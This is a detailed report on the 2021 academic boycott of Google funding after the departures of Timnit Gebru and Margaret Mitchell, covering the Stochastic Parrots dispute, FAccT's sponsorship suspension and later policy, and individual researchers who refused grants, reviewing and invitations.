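# The academic boycott of Google funding over Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

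## The dispute at Google and the call to refuse its money

In 2021 an academic conference, three groups that support under-represented researchers and a handful of individual academics refused Google's money or invitations in protest at its treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The two computer scientists had led the Ethical AI team within Google Research, which studied the social harms of artificial intelligence. This report calls the refusals a "boycott" for convenience, though most of the people involved said "pause", "decline" or "end".

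Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016 and started the team the following year, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Gebru joined her as co-lead in September 2018. Gebru was already known outside her field, mostly for work showing that some facial recognition products did badly on people with darker skin, and she had co-founded Black in AI, an organisation for Black researchers. Both women complained to their superiors about sexism, harassment and exclusion in the research division well before the events of late 2020. Google told Bloomberg that many of these accounts were inaccurate.

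### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and Gebru's departure

In the autumn of 2020, Gebru, Mitchell, several Google colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a paper called "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" The paper was about large language models, systems that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Google had a commercial stake in these models because one of them, BERT, helped run its search engine.

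Bender gave a draft to a journalist, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the four risks the paper raised. The first was the money and carbon emissions involved in training large models. The paper cited an earlier estimate that a single training run of BERT produced about 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco, and that one far more elaborate training method produced 626,155 pounds. The second was that the training text comes from the internet, contains racism and sexism, and is too large for anyone to document or audit. The third was that the race for bigger models drew effort away from systems that might actually understand language. The fourth was that fluent machine text makes it easy to fool people.

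Google told Gebru either to withdraw the paper from the conference the authors had submitted it to or to take the Google employees' names off it. Everyone agrees on this, but there are two accounts of the rest. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the main document on each side.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's version in an email to staff on 3 December. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper internally only a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication", because it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru answered with a list of conditions for staying at Google, including the names of everyone Dean and Megan Kacholia, a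 vice-president, had consulted about the paper. She said she would leave and work out an end date if Google refused. Dean said the company accepted her decision to resign.

Gebru had given her side a few days earlier, in a message to an internal mailing list for women and their allies. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before it was written, had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment, and in two months had heard nothing from the policy staff except requests for updates. She then got a couple of hours' notice of a meeting, where her manager's manager ordered her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but nobody would tell her who had written them. She advised her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she argued, nobody held the leadership accountable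 for the results.

On 2 December, while Gebru was on holiday, one of her own staff texted her that Google had accepted her resignation. She tweeted that the company had "immediately fired" her. She later clarified that no one had told her so in those words, according to *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits*, a CNN report republished by KTVZ. Google had turned down her conditions and made the resignation immediate because it considered her message to the mailing list improper for a manager. She calls this "resignating", meaning that Google accepted a resignation she says she never offered.

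The two sides disagree more about whether Gebru resigned or was dismissed than about what happened. Gebru had set conditions and raised the possibility of leaving. Google ended her employment immediately instead of agreeing on a departure date with her. Whether she resigned depends on whether a conditional offer to leave later counts as giving notice.

The evidence tends to support Gebru on how Google handled the paper. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce the two-week rule evenly, and Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. The evidence on the paper's content is more mixed. MIT Technology Review reported that the draft had 128 references and mentioned work on smaller, cheaper models and on measuring bias, but Dean's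 complaint was about work on reducing bias. He criticized the paper again at a staff meeting in February 2021, where he objected to citing environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", according to *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), a Reuters story republished by BusinessLIVE.

The day after Gebru's exit, Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group formed in 2018 around a mass walkout of Google staff, published a petition in her support. Nearly 600 employees had signed by the morning of 4 December, according to Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. The count eventually reached 2,695 employees and 4,302 outside supporters, according to *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline! #RecruitMeNot until Google meets accountability demands*, a pledge by the student campaigners No Tech For Tyrants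 not to work for the company. The signatories called on Google to have Dean, Kacholia and the others responsible explain the rejection to the Ethical AI team, to give a public explanation, and to commit firmly to research integrity and academic freedom.

The team sent management its own list of demands on 16 December. Eidelson and Bergen (2020) report in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* that the team wanted Kacholia out of its reporting line and apologies to Gebru from Kacholia and Dean. It also wanted Google to invite Gebru back at a higher level, but she did not return.

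### Mitchell's dismissal and Google's internal review

Mitchell criticised Google's conduct on Twitter, and in January 2021 the company locked her out of her work account. Google said it was investigating why she had downloaded a large number of files and shared them with people outside the company. A source told Axios that she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru (*Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry*, 2021).

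Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February. Its statement, which Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) prints in full, cited "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Google's treatment of Gebru. Unlike in Gebru's case, there was no dispute over whether she had resigned. She and Google publicly disagreed more about why she had moved the files than about whether she had moved them.

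On the same day Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit. It did not say what the inquiry had found. Dean wrote in a memo that the company "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", and he apologised for that. He also announced several changes:

- Human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures.
- Google would more than double the staff who work on retaining employees.
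- Diversity goals would count in the evaluation and pay of vice-presidents and above.
- The company would streamline its process for publishing research and clarify the rules on sensitive topics.

A day earlier, Google had put ten teams, including Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, a Black vice-president and engineer known for her work on internet telephony. At the February staff meeting, managers promised a risk questionnaire for research projects by the end of June and said most papers would need no extra vetting.

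Gebru replied on Twitter that Google had got rid of her for asking for things and now proposed to do some of them, without holding anyone to account. A Google spokesperson told VentureBeat, in *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*, that the diversity changes met the organisation's needs and were not a response to any particular team. Google would run all of these changes itself, and outsiders could not check whether a paper had reached a conference in the form its authors intended. This lack of outside oversight explains much of what Google's critics asked for next.

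### How Google's money reached academic research

Google paid for a fair amount of academic work, most directly through grants to professors, so academics had something to withhold. The Google Research Scholar award gives early-career professors up to $60,000 with no conditions. Google announced the first round of 77 awards in April 2021 (Saei, 2021, *Announcing the 2021 Research Scholar Program Recipients*). By August 2025 the programme had paid out nearly $23 million for 400 projects, or roughly $57,000 each (Gardner, 2025, *Beyond the Research Scholar program*). Google also had older schemes, and a spokesperson said in 2021 that the company had made more than 6,500 academic and research grants over 15 years.

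Google offered fellowships to doctoral students. In North America, these covered tuition and fees and provided a stipend and a Google mentor for up to three years, according to USC Viterbi's *Google PhD Fellowship program for North America* (2019). *Announcing the 2020 Google PhD Fellows* (Kim, 2020) reports that about 500 students worldwide had benefited since 2009.

Google also paid modest sums to sponsor conferences. Sponsors get acknowledgement, a logo on the website, free places or access to the people attending. In 2020, Google and other subsidiaries of its parent company, Alphabet, were among the $20,000 "platinum" and $10,000 "gold" sponsors of ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine learning conferences. KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, another republished CNN report, gives those prices. Since 2018, Google had also sponsored every ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability,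 and Transparency (FAccT), a yearly meeting on the social effects of algorithms. Gebru co-founded FAccT, and she and her co-authors had submitted the disputed paper to it.

One Research Scholar award at the full rate was therefore worth as much as three platinum sponsorships, but these sums mattered little to Google's finances. CNN's reporter thought the company risked losing reputation and, with it, some of its ability to attract talent.

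In 2017, Google addressed whether its money affected what academics studied, after a watchdog called the Campaign for Accountability criticised its payments to scholars. In *Responding to the "Campaign for Accountability" report on academic research*, the company said it required grantees to disclose its support and did not give grants to shape their later scholarship.

The most cited argument on the other side appeared a few months before Gebru's exit. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They identified four purposes of tobacco funding from the literature: to make the industry look responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to steer individual scientists' questions, and to find sympathetic academics whom the industry could use. They then looked for parallels in technology.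 They also argued that Google already accepted that funding biases research, because in its 2017 defence it had dismissed the watchdog's work on the grounds that its rival Oracle funded the watchdog.

To gauge the scale, they checked the websites and CVs of computer science research faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to see whether each person had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies.

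| Faculty at the four universities | Had received company funding | Had not | Unknown | Share of those with known funding | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| At least one AI ethics paper since 2015 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

The 58% in the second row has been applied too broadly. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*, for example, reports that nearly 60% of researchers at four prominent universities take money from major technology companies. The 58% is 19 of the 33 people who had published on AI ethics and had enough information online to classify. For computer science as a whole the figure is 52%, which excludes 118 people whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish. If they were included, the share could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. With only 33 people in the ethics group, the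 gap between 52% and 58% is too small to show that ethics researchers depended on company money more than their colleagues did.

The count covers 14 companies and whole careers, so it is a poor guide to how many people relied on Google in 2021, and it does not measure any effect on their research. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that they could not prove any intent to influence academia, since the tobacco industry's motives came to light only through litigation and no comparable documents existed for technology companies. They also conceded that four elite universities do not represent the rest, and that technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, have a broadly positive record. Their figures do establish that company money was ordinary in these departments. They thought such funding acceptable for many technical problems, but wanted people who study the social effects of a company's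 products to be financially independent of it.

### Google Walkout's call of 8 March 2021

Google Walkout for Real Change took a similar view, in much stronger terms. On 8 March 2021 it published an open letter, "The Future Must Be Ethical: #MakeAIEthical", this time addressed to people outside the company. Its central request, quoted by Inside Higher Ed, was that universities and other research organisations, especially those with a "human-centered" focus, publicly commit to taking no more of Google's money "until it commits to clear and externally enforced and validated standards of research integrity". External enforcement mattered because Google had just promised to improve its own review process, and the group wanted one that Google did not control. Because the condition was about standards, reinstating Gebru and Mitchell would not by itself have met it.

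The group asked conferences to decline sponsorship from organisations that retaliate against researchers, and named Google as one. It also asked them to require companies to submit their rules for approving publications along with their papers, and to refuse to review any paper that lawyers or similar corporate representatives had edited. It asked lawmakers to strengthen protection for whistleblowers.

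The demand about lawyers arose from a complaint in February by Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher. He emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" changes by company lawyers to a paper on how language models leak their training data. BusinessLIVE reports that, by his account, the lawyers had "concerns" changed to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had the authors delete references to Google technology and a finding that models leaked copyrighted text. Google denied trying to control the paper's tone and said its lawyers had corrected inaccurate legal terms. A conference reviewer could not have told whether Carlini or Google was right. A rule against all edits by lawyers would have spared reviewers that question, but it would also have excluded papers in which the lawyers had only fixed a mistake.

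The refusals began before the letter. Some researchers started declining to review Google's papers in December, as VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reported. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in the week before the letter came out, and Google Walkout pointed to the conference's decision as an example for others to follow.

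## How the FAccT conference dropped Google, and what it did next

### The 2021 suspension

FAccT's decision became public a week after Google dismissed Mitchell. On 26 February 2021, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a member of the conference's programme committee, tweeted that FAccT would pause its relationship with Google. Michael Ekstrand, a computer scientist at Boise State University who shared the job of finding sponsors, confirmed this to VentureBeat on 2 March.

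Ekstrand said FAccT's Executive Committee had made the decision after concluding that Google's sponsorship would not be in the community's interests and would impede the conference's Strategic Plan. In his press statements, he did not name Gebru or Mitchell or set any condition for Google's return. He told Times Higher Education that FAccT would revisit its sponsorship policy before the next conference, and that Google would then be on "equal footing" with other sponsors. FAccT's position was much milder than what Google Walkout asked of academics a few days later.

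VentureBeat found that the conference website listed Gebru as an adviser on data and algorithm evaluation and a programme committee chair, and Mitchell as a programme co-chair. Under the by-laws Ekstrand described, the sponsorship chairs and the Executive Committee chose the sponsors, so neither woman's role included a say in that decision. FAccT also published the "Stochastic Parrots" paper that year, and a version released just before the conference listed "Shmargaret Scmitchell" as an author.

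Google lost little in practice. Its researchers could still attend and present their work, Ekstrand told Inside Higher Ed, and he would not say whether FAccT had refunded the company. DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, remained a sponsor. That year's other sponsors included Facebook, Twitter, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022).

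### The 2022 vote

For its next conference FAccT put a procedure in writing. FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* for 2022 describes it as a short-term measure, so that the chairs could start signing up sponsors while a working group thought about a permanent policy. It worked like this:

1. The sponsorship chairs emailed the name of a proposed sponsor to the Steering Committee, FAccT's larger governing body.
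2. Members had at least a week to object. An objection had to be about that particular sponsor, cite evidence, and explain why its money would impede the Strategic Plan.
3. If at least two members objected to a returning sponsor, the committee voted. It voted on every new sponsor regardless.
4. FAccT accepted the sponsor unless a quorum of half the committee plus one voted and a majority of the non-blank votes were to decline.
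5. If too few members voted, the Executive Committee could still decline the sponsor by a majority in a separate ballot.

The Steering Committee had 72 members in July 2023, which makes the quorum 37. If exactly 37 people vote and nobody leaves the ballot blank, 19 votes, about a quarter of the committee, are enough to reject a sponsor. If only 36 people vote, the sponsor is accepted even if all of them want to decline it, unless the Executive Committee steps in. A member who supports a company that already has 36 votes against it would therefore do better not to vote, because a 37th vote, even in the company's favour, would complete the quorum and cause it to be rejected.

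*FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) reports that the committee rejected two companies for 2022, Google and Meta, but does not give the objections. Both companies had sponsored FAccT before, so if the chairs treated them as returning sponsors, at least two members must have objected to each.

DeepMind paid $75,000 for the top sponsorship level. In return, FAccT offered a large logo on the website, thanks in the opening and closing remarks, up to eight free registrations, and the contact details of attendees who had agreed to share them. Through DeepMind, Alphabet still had access to every sponsor benefit a year after FAccT first dropped Google.

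### What the sponsors paid for

FAccT raised $365,000 from sponsors in 2022. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and the foundation Luminate gave $75,000 each, and six smaller sponsors gave the remaining $65,000. Companies supplied 71% of the total and foundations 29%. Registration fees brought in another $187,000, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society behind the conference, gave a one-off $223,000.

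Barocas and Hildebrandt set out the spending, and distinguish the costs of holding the conference at all from the things that are desirable but optional:

| Spending in 2022 | Amount | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| Travel support and accessibility grants | $190,000 | No |
| Catering | $130,000 | No |
| ACM fee | $110,000 | Yes |
| Venue | $96,500 | Yes |
| Diversity scholars and community keynote | $80,000 | No |
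| Event management and project support | $55,000 | Yes |
| Invited speakers | $50,000 | No |
| Streaming | $40,000 | Yes |
| Online platform and transcription | $35,000 | Yes |
| Total | $786,500 | |

They put the essential costs at $386,500, nearly $200,000 more than registration brought in. But the five essential items add up to $336,500, which makes the gap about $150,000. The extra $50,000 matches the line for invited speakers, so they may have included that line by mistake.

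Registration and ACM's gift came to $410,000, enough on either figure for FAccT to hold a bare version of the 2022 conference without sponsors. It would have had to find another $270,000 for travel, accessibility and diversity programmes, or cut them. It also could not have counted on doing this again, because the gift was about to run out. FAccT asked sponsors for no more than $75,000 each, so rejecting Google and Meta cost it perhaps $150,000 at most.

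### The argument about corporate sponsors

The Executive Committee commissioned the review after a dispute within FAccT. In 2021 a group of members wrote to the committee to complain, among other things, that authors did not have to disclose their funding and that companies were sponsoring and co-writing audits of their own products. Steering Committee members then debated by email for two weeks. The Executive Committee asked the two reviewers to seriously consider whether FAccT should seek money only from foundations. One of them, Solon Barocas, worked for Microsoft Research, and the review discloses that he had a conflict of interest.

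Barocas and Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar, identified six risks of corporate sponsorship. Sponsors might distort the research agenda, compromise the integrity of the research, or gain legitimacy they had not earned. Their presence might deter people from attending. Sponsors would also have an advantage in recruiting, and a conference that depended on them would find it hard to refuse their demands. Barocas and Hildebrandt still favored taking company money, with safeguards.

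One of their reasons was that sponsorship works as a kind of tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. They would have preferred a real tax, spent by independent public bodies, but did not expect one soon. They were also wary of relying on foundations, because many got their money from the technology industry or invest in it, and because FAccT would compete for grants with campaign groups that have no other source of funding.

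The comparison with a tax is weak on an important point, because a company can stop paying whenever it likes, and it gets a logo and access to potential recruits for its money. An organisation that comes to rely on such voluntary payments is exposed to the pressure listed among the six risks. The point about foundations is stronger, since it applies to anyone who wants FAccT to replace Google's money with somebody else's.

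Young and colleagues had already argued the opposite case at FAccT in June 2022. They said that technology companies take part in the conference to certify their commitment to ethics, and that FAccT provides this certification while keeping the people whom algorithms harm at its margins. As evidence that funding influences research, they cited medicine, where many reviews have found that company-funded trials tend to produce results that favor the company. This happens even when the methods are sound, because companies can choose what to publish and how to interpret it.

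Their main example from FAccT was a 2021 paper by Wilson and colleagues about Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. The researchers found that the software met a US guideline under which no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Pymetrics had funded the research team and set the scope of the audit, and four of the eight authors, including the chief executive, worked there. The company later advertised its product as "independently audited". Wilson also sat on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper.

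The published paper disclosed the company's funding, its employees' part in the work and the limits on the audit. Young and colleagues accepted that a fully independent audit might have reached the same result, but they objected that the paper would probably never have appeared if the software had failed the audit.

This is good evidence about research that companies pay for, but it tells us little about conference sponsorship. Pymetrics was not on FAccT's list of sponsors, and a ban on Google's logo would not have affected the paper. Barocas and Hildebrandt were instructed to consider only sponsorship, so they did not address this kind of case. The example does weaken their case for double-blind review, in which reviewers do not know who wrote a paper, as a protection for research integrity. Young and colleagues pointed out that the anonymity had probably hidden the company's role from the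 reviewers.

The claim that corporate money shuts out criticism is harder to assess. FAccT accepted a paper by Young and colleagues that attacked the conference, and AIAL (2026), a research group in Ireland, announced that it would present a paper there called "Big AI's Regulatory Capture". Young and colleagues argued that publishing critical papers beside company-funded ones makes both look like parts of one respectable consensus. They may be right, but then almost nothing FAccT publishes could count as evidence against their view.

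They wanted a field-wide register of research funding, more activists and advocates at the conference (perhaps even a majority), and open debates in place of what they saw as false agreement. They did not ask FAccT to stop taking corporate money outright. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a survey by Laufer and colleagues, recorded similar worries about industry, although only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied.

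Both sides worried about who made the decisions. Barocas and Hildebrandt found that 18 of the 72 Steering Committee members and two of the six Executive Committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences. Seven of the 18 were connected to Microsoft. Under the written procedure, an employee of one sponsor could vote on a competitor, and the reviewers recommended that such members abstain.

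They were also uneasy about the 2022 vote because they feared that FAccT would end up rejecting only the companies that had recently been in the news, and not others much like them. Even so, they opposed detailed criteria, which they thought would produce legalistic quarrels and make each acceptance look more like an endorsement. They proposed a disclaimer and case-by-case judgment instead. This leaves their worry largely unresolved, since a committee without criteria is likely to object to whichever companies have recently been in the news.

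### Which recommendations FAccT adopted

The review made 22 recommendations, which were still awaiting the Steering Committee's approval in August 2023. Some of its ideas were in force before it was published. The table compares the 2022 rules with FAccT's 2023 *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, written before that June's conference, and its current *Sponsorship Policy*.

| Recommendation | 2022 | 2023 | Current |
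|---|---|---|---|
| State that taking money implies no endorsement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vote only if two or more members object | Returning sponsors only | Yes | Yes |
| Publish the budget online, with each sponsor's amount | No | Budget shown at town hall | Projected budget at town hall, final one on FAccT's Slack |
| Take no more than 20% of sponsorship money from one sponsor | No | No | No |
| Set quotas for money from industry and other sectors | No | No | No |
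| Bar members with ties to a sponsor or its competitors from voting | No | No | No |

FAccT also put the review itself online, as its authors had asked. Most of the changes it made concern disclosure. The policy leaves out the proposed limits on how much companies could give and who could vote on them, though FAccT may have dealt with voting in its by-laws. The 20% limit would have made little difference, because each of the four largest sponsors in 2022 gave 20.5%, only about $2,000 over it.

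FAccT has loosened its wording on sponsors' parties. Young and colleagues had complained about a lavish Facebook reception at the 2020 conference in Barcelona, and the 2023 rules barred sponsors from organising parties or events alongside FAccT. The conference now withholds support only from events for recruitment, brand promotion or similar aims, and says the wider question is under review.

### The return of Google and Meta

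ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025) thanked Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and others, for supporting that year's FAccT. Accepting Meta's support clearly reversed the 2022 vote. Google's case is less clear because DeepMind had never stopped being a sponsor. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. After that, FAccT could no longer take DeepMind's money and keep Google's name off its sponsor list.

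It is unclear when either company returned. Holistic AI (2023), which sells software for governing AI systems, announced that it was sponsoring the 2023 conference, and Microsoft's *FAccT 2024* (2024) records the company's support the following year, but neither mentions Google or Meta. FAccT appears to have given no public explanation for their return. ACM's announcement does not mention a vote, and there may not have been one, because the rules in force since 2023 allowed both companies to return without a ballot unless two Steering Committee members objected.

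The 2025 keynote speakers included Kristian Lum of Google DeepMind and Venkatasubramanian, whose tweet first revealed the break with Google. AI Scholar's *ACM FAccT 2026* (2026) lists Michael Madaio of Google as a 2026 programme chair alongside Luke Stark, who turned down Google's money in 2021.

At FAccT's 2025 town hall, an attendee criticised the conference's corporate funding and got a standing ovation. Dudy, Simson and Long, who were there, then ran an online poll in which members could propose statements and vote on them (*Taking Stock at FAccT*, 2026). Opinion in the poll was much more divided than the ovation suggested. 34% agreed that big corporations should not sponsor FAccT, 43% disagreed and the rest passed. Only 3% wanted to reduce the need for sponsors by ending financial support for attendees, and 72% opposed it.

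The poll had 128 participants, about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main Slack channel. They chose to take part, and someone could have voted twice from different devices, so the nine-point difference does not establish that most of the community wants corporate sponsors. The results do suggest that refusing sponsors is difficult because members like what the money pays for and have not agreed on where else to get it. Google provided the computing resources for the study.

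### Other conferences

Conferences had turned away sponsors before 2021, usually Palantir, a data analysis company that worked for US immigration enforcement. CPDP, a European privacy conference, stopped taking Palantir's money in 2016 after speakers pulled out, according to Klaudia Jaźwińska's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*, a post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University.

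Jaźwińska had also checked the websites of the 25 leading computer science conferences for their sponsors between 2019 and 2021. In CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* she reported that the ten companies that supported the most conferences included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and DeepMind. The only non-corporate donor among the most frequent and generous sponsors was the US National Science Foundation, which usually gave $15,000 to $25,000. She asked conferences to be open about company funding and to decide in advance which companies' money they would not accept, but she did not want them to refuse company money altogether.

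Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, objected in the comments that she had not shown any actual control over research. At the conferences he knew, he wrote, registration fees covered the core costs, and company money paid for extras such as student travel, which organisers could cut if they had to. But at FAccT in 2022, fees covered little more than half of the essential costs. FAccT therefore took a larger financial risk than many of the conferences that kept Google. It was also under more pressure to act, because Gebru had helped to found it and its subject was the conduct of companies like Google.

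The large machine learning and language conferences do not appear to have followed FAccT's example. NeurIPS told VentureBeat in March 2021 that it would revise its sponsorship policy, but it was responding to concerns about Huawei, which had reportedly built a system to detect Uighur Muslims for the Chinese authorities. Google had an "Industry Partner Talk" at ICML in 2026, in which Goyal and Ni presented *Shift Happens*, on why models that handle both text and images fail in real use.

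Barocas and Hildebrandt note that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose annual meeting covers language technology, adapted its sponsorship policy directly from FAccT's. But ACL did not follow FAccT in dropping Google. ACL's *Sponsors* (2023) lists Google in the "diamond" tier and DeepMind one level below, and its *Sponsors* (2025) lists Google in the diamond tier again. The list from ACL (2026), published while the organisers were still looking for sponsors, does not include Google. It also omits Amazon and IBM, which had both sponsored the year before, so a late protest over Gebru and Mitchell is an unlikely explanation.

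## Researchers who refused grants, invitations and reviewing

### Refusing to review Google's papers

Individual academics acted nearly three months before FAccT did, starting with peer review. In the week after Gebru's exit, some AI researchers began refusing to review Google's papers until the company changed its stance on her. Conferences rely on researchers to judge submissions, usually for no pay. VentureBeat noted that Google contributed more research to AI conferences than anyone else in the world, so it presumably also relied on more unpaid reviewing than anyone else.

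A reviewer who wants to avoid Google's papers has to know which ones they are, but many conferences hide the authors' names. FAccT (2026) described how this worked in its latest reviewing round. The organisers rejected papers that broke the anonymity rules and sent each of the remaining 933 to three reviewers, so they needed nearly 2,800 reviews from 640 people. An area chair oversaw each paper and could overrule the reviewers. A small group of reviewers and area chairs stopped responding, and FAccT did not say why. The organisers followed up with them, then passed their papers to emergency reviewers.

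The average reviewer had 4.4 papers. At a conference with that workload, one person who withdraws in protest leaves four or five reviews to other volunteers, and Google's papers still go ahead. If many people withdrew, the conference would be in trouble, because FAccT was already short of reviewers in 2026. But the delays would affect every author, not only Google's.

Scott Niekum, who worked on robotics and machine learning at the University of Texas at Austin, mentioned Google's enormous presence among reviewers as well as authors. James Vincent included the comment in a report for The Verge, which Low (2021) reposted in *Google Has Ruined Its Reputation With AI Researchers. Is the Damage Irreparable?* Each outsider who gave up reviewing altogether would have increased Google's share of the remaining reviewers. Hugo Larochelle, who led Google's AI research group in Montreal, was the general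 chair of NeurIPS that December. He praised Gebru's work to VentureBeat but did not answer its question about corporate influence on research.

It is unclear how many people refused to review, or whether their refusals harmed any Google paper. The refusals probably mattered more as public statements than as a way to delay Google's research.

### Luke Stark's grant

Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Ontario, studies the social and ethical effects of AI. In late November 2020 he applied for a Google Research Scholar award. He told CNN he applied because he thought Google was building a very strong ethical AI team that might come to lead the industry. By 2 December, Gebru was no longer at Google.

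On 10 March 2021 Google offered Stark a $60,000 award to study how companies were introducing AI that detects emotions. Two days earlier, Google Walkout had published its call to refuse the company's money. According to KTVZ, Stark's first thought was that he had to turn the award down. He talked to colleagues, who said they would support him either way, and sent his answer the following Friday.

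He thanked Google for its confidence in his research and declined the award "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell", their teammates and others who had faced similar situations. He said he looked forward to possibly working with Google Research once its leaders had reflected on their decision, addressed the harm they had caused, and committed "in word and deed" to critical research and to products that support equity and justice.

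Stark's conditions were looser than Google Walkout's demand for externally enforced standards. He set no test or deadline, and only he could say whether Google had done enough. That is reasonable for a personal decision, but it gave Google no definite step to take.

Stark announced the refusal on Twitter and added that many people could not afford to do the same. His department had enough money without the award. Gebru told CNN that turning down Google's money was "a pretty huge deal", especially for someone early in their career.

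A Google spokesperson told CNN that Stark was the first person to turn down any of the company's more than 6,500 grants. That count excludes academics who decided not to apply, so it doesn't show how many were avoiding Google's money.

Stark's award came without conditions, so Google was offering him more freedom to criticise emotion-detecting AI than its own employees had on closely related subjects. In 2020, according to Reuters reporting that Vincent summarised, Google had introduced an extra review for its researchers' papers on "sensitive topics", including facial recognition and sentiment analysis (software that judges the feelings people express). Staff who wrote about these topics had to consult lawyers and public relations advisers. Anyone who thought Google was suppressing research could see this as a reason to accept the money, since it would have paid for criticism that the company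 did not control.

### The robotics event and Vijay Chidambaram

In March 2021 two academics tweeted that they would not attend an invitation-only robotics research event that Google was holding online. One of them, Cornell robotics professor Hadas Kress-Gazit, had received her invitation in January and became more reluctant as the event approached. She told CNN that she did not want to deal with companies that treated top researchers this way, and that nobody had even apologised to Gebru and Mitchell. By then, Dean had apologised for how the company handled Gebru's exit, and Google's chief executive had apologised for causing some employees to question their place at the company.

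Niekum said Gebru's and Mitchell's treatment made him question Google's commitment to ethics and diversity. He also worried that the company would suppress science that conflicted with its business. Kress-Gazit had a similar concern. She said Google's published results would be "the truth but not the whole truth", since she trusted them to be correct but did not trust the company to publish everything.

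Those who stayed away lost little besides a chance to meet Google's researchers and the other guests. Kress-Gazit expected the protest to have little effect on Google, calling it "a drop in the ocean" compared with all the academics who collaborated with the company or worked there part-time.

Vijay Chidambaram, an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin, had taken $30,000 from Google for a research project in 2018. He told CNN that he could not in good conscience accept more from a company that treated its employees this way, and that he would not seek its support until it changed. Chidambaram studies storage systems, which have little to do with AI ethics, and he objected to Google's conduct as an employer. Unlike Stark, he was not turning down a specific offer, so it is hard to say what he gave up.

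### The students' pledge

Students who signed *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline!*, a pledge organised by No Tech For Tyrants, promised not to work for Google or let it recruit them until it had "truly met" Google Walkout's demands. The pledge quotes the demands in the group's December 2020 petition but not the later demand for external enforcement. Outsiders could see whether Google had explained itself in public, but they would have had to ask the Ethical AI team whether managers had met with it.

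The page had 719 signatures in May 2026, about a sixth of the number of outside supporters on Google Walkout's own petition. Signing a pledge commits people to more than signing a petition does, so a lower count is to be expected. The count does not measure how many signatories turned down a job or an interview, or how many Google would have wanted to hire.

In 2018 an earlier group of students pledged to refuse job interviews at Google over Project Maven, under which the company supplied the US Defense Department with AI to analyse drone footage. Gizmodo's *Students Pledge to Refuse Job Interviews at Google* reports that a senior executive had told employees the week before that Google would not renew the contract. The company had therefore conceded the main point, after fierce resistance from its own staff, before the pledge made the news. It had made no similar concession when students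 acted in 2021.

### Who could afford to refuse

Three of the four academics, Stark, Niekum and Chidambaram, were assistant professors, a rank at which most North American academics do not yet have a permanent post, so the refusals did not come mainly from people too senior to need Google. However, Stark said he could manage without the award, and the other three gave up no money that Google had already offered them.

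A student group at Stanford wanted the faculty senate to debate banning Google from recruiting on campus until it offered to reinstate its AI ethics team. Ruth, who posted the group's petition and wrote about the response on Substack, reported more than 19,000 hits in the first day. After two days, the only tenured professor who had signed was her boyfriend. One supporter told her that Google's money helped to make up for a "miserable university salary". Another hoped to work in technology and feared that speaking up about Google would only do harm. Ruth chose which replies to publish, so they don't show how common these worries were, but they support Stark's remark that many people couldn't afford to refuse.

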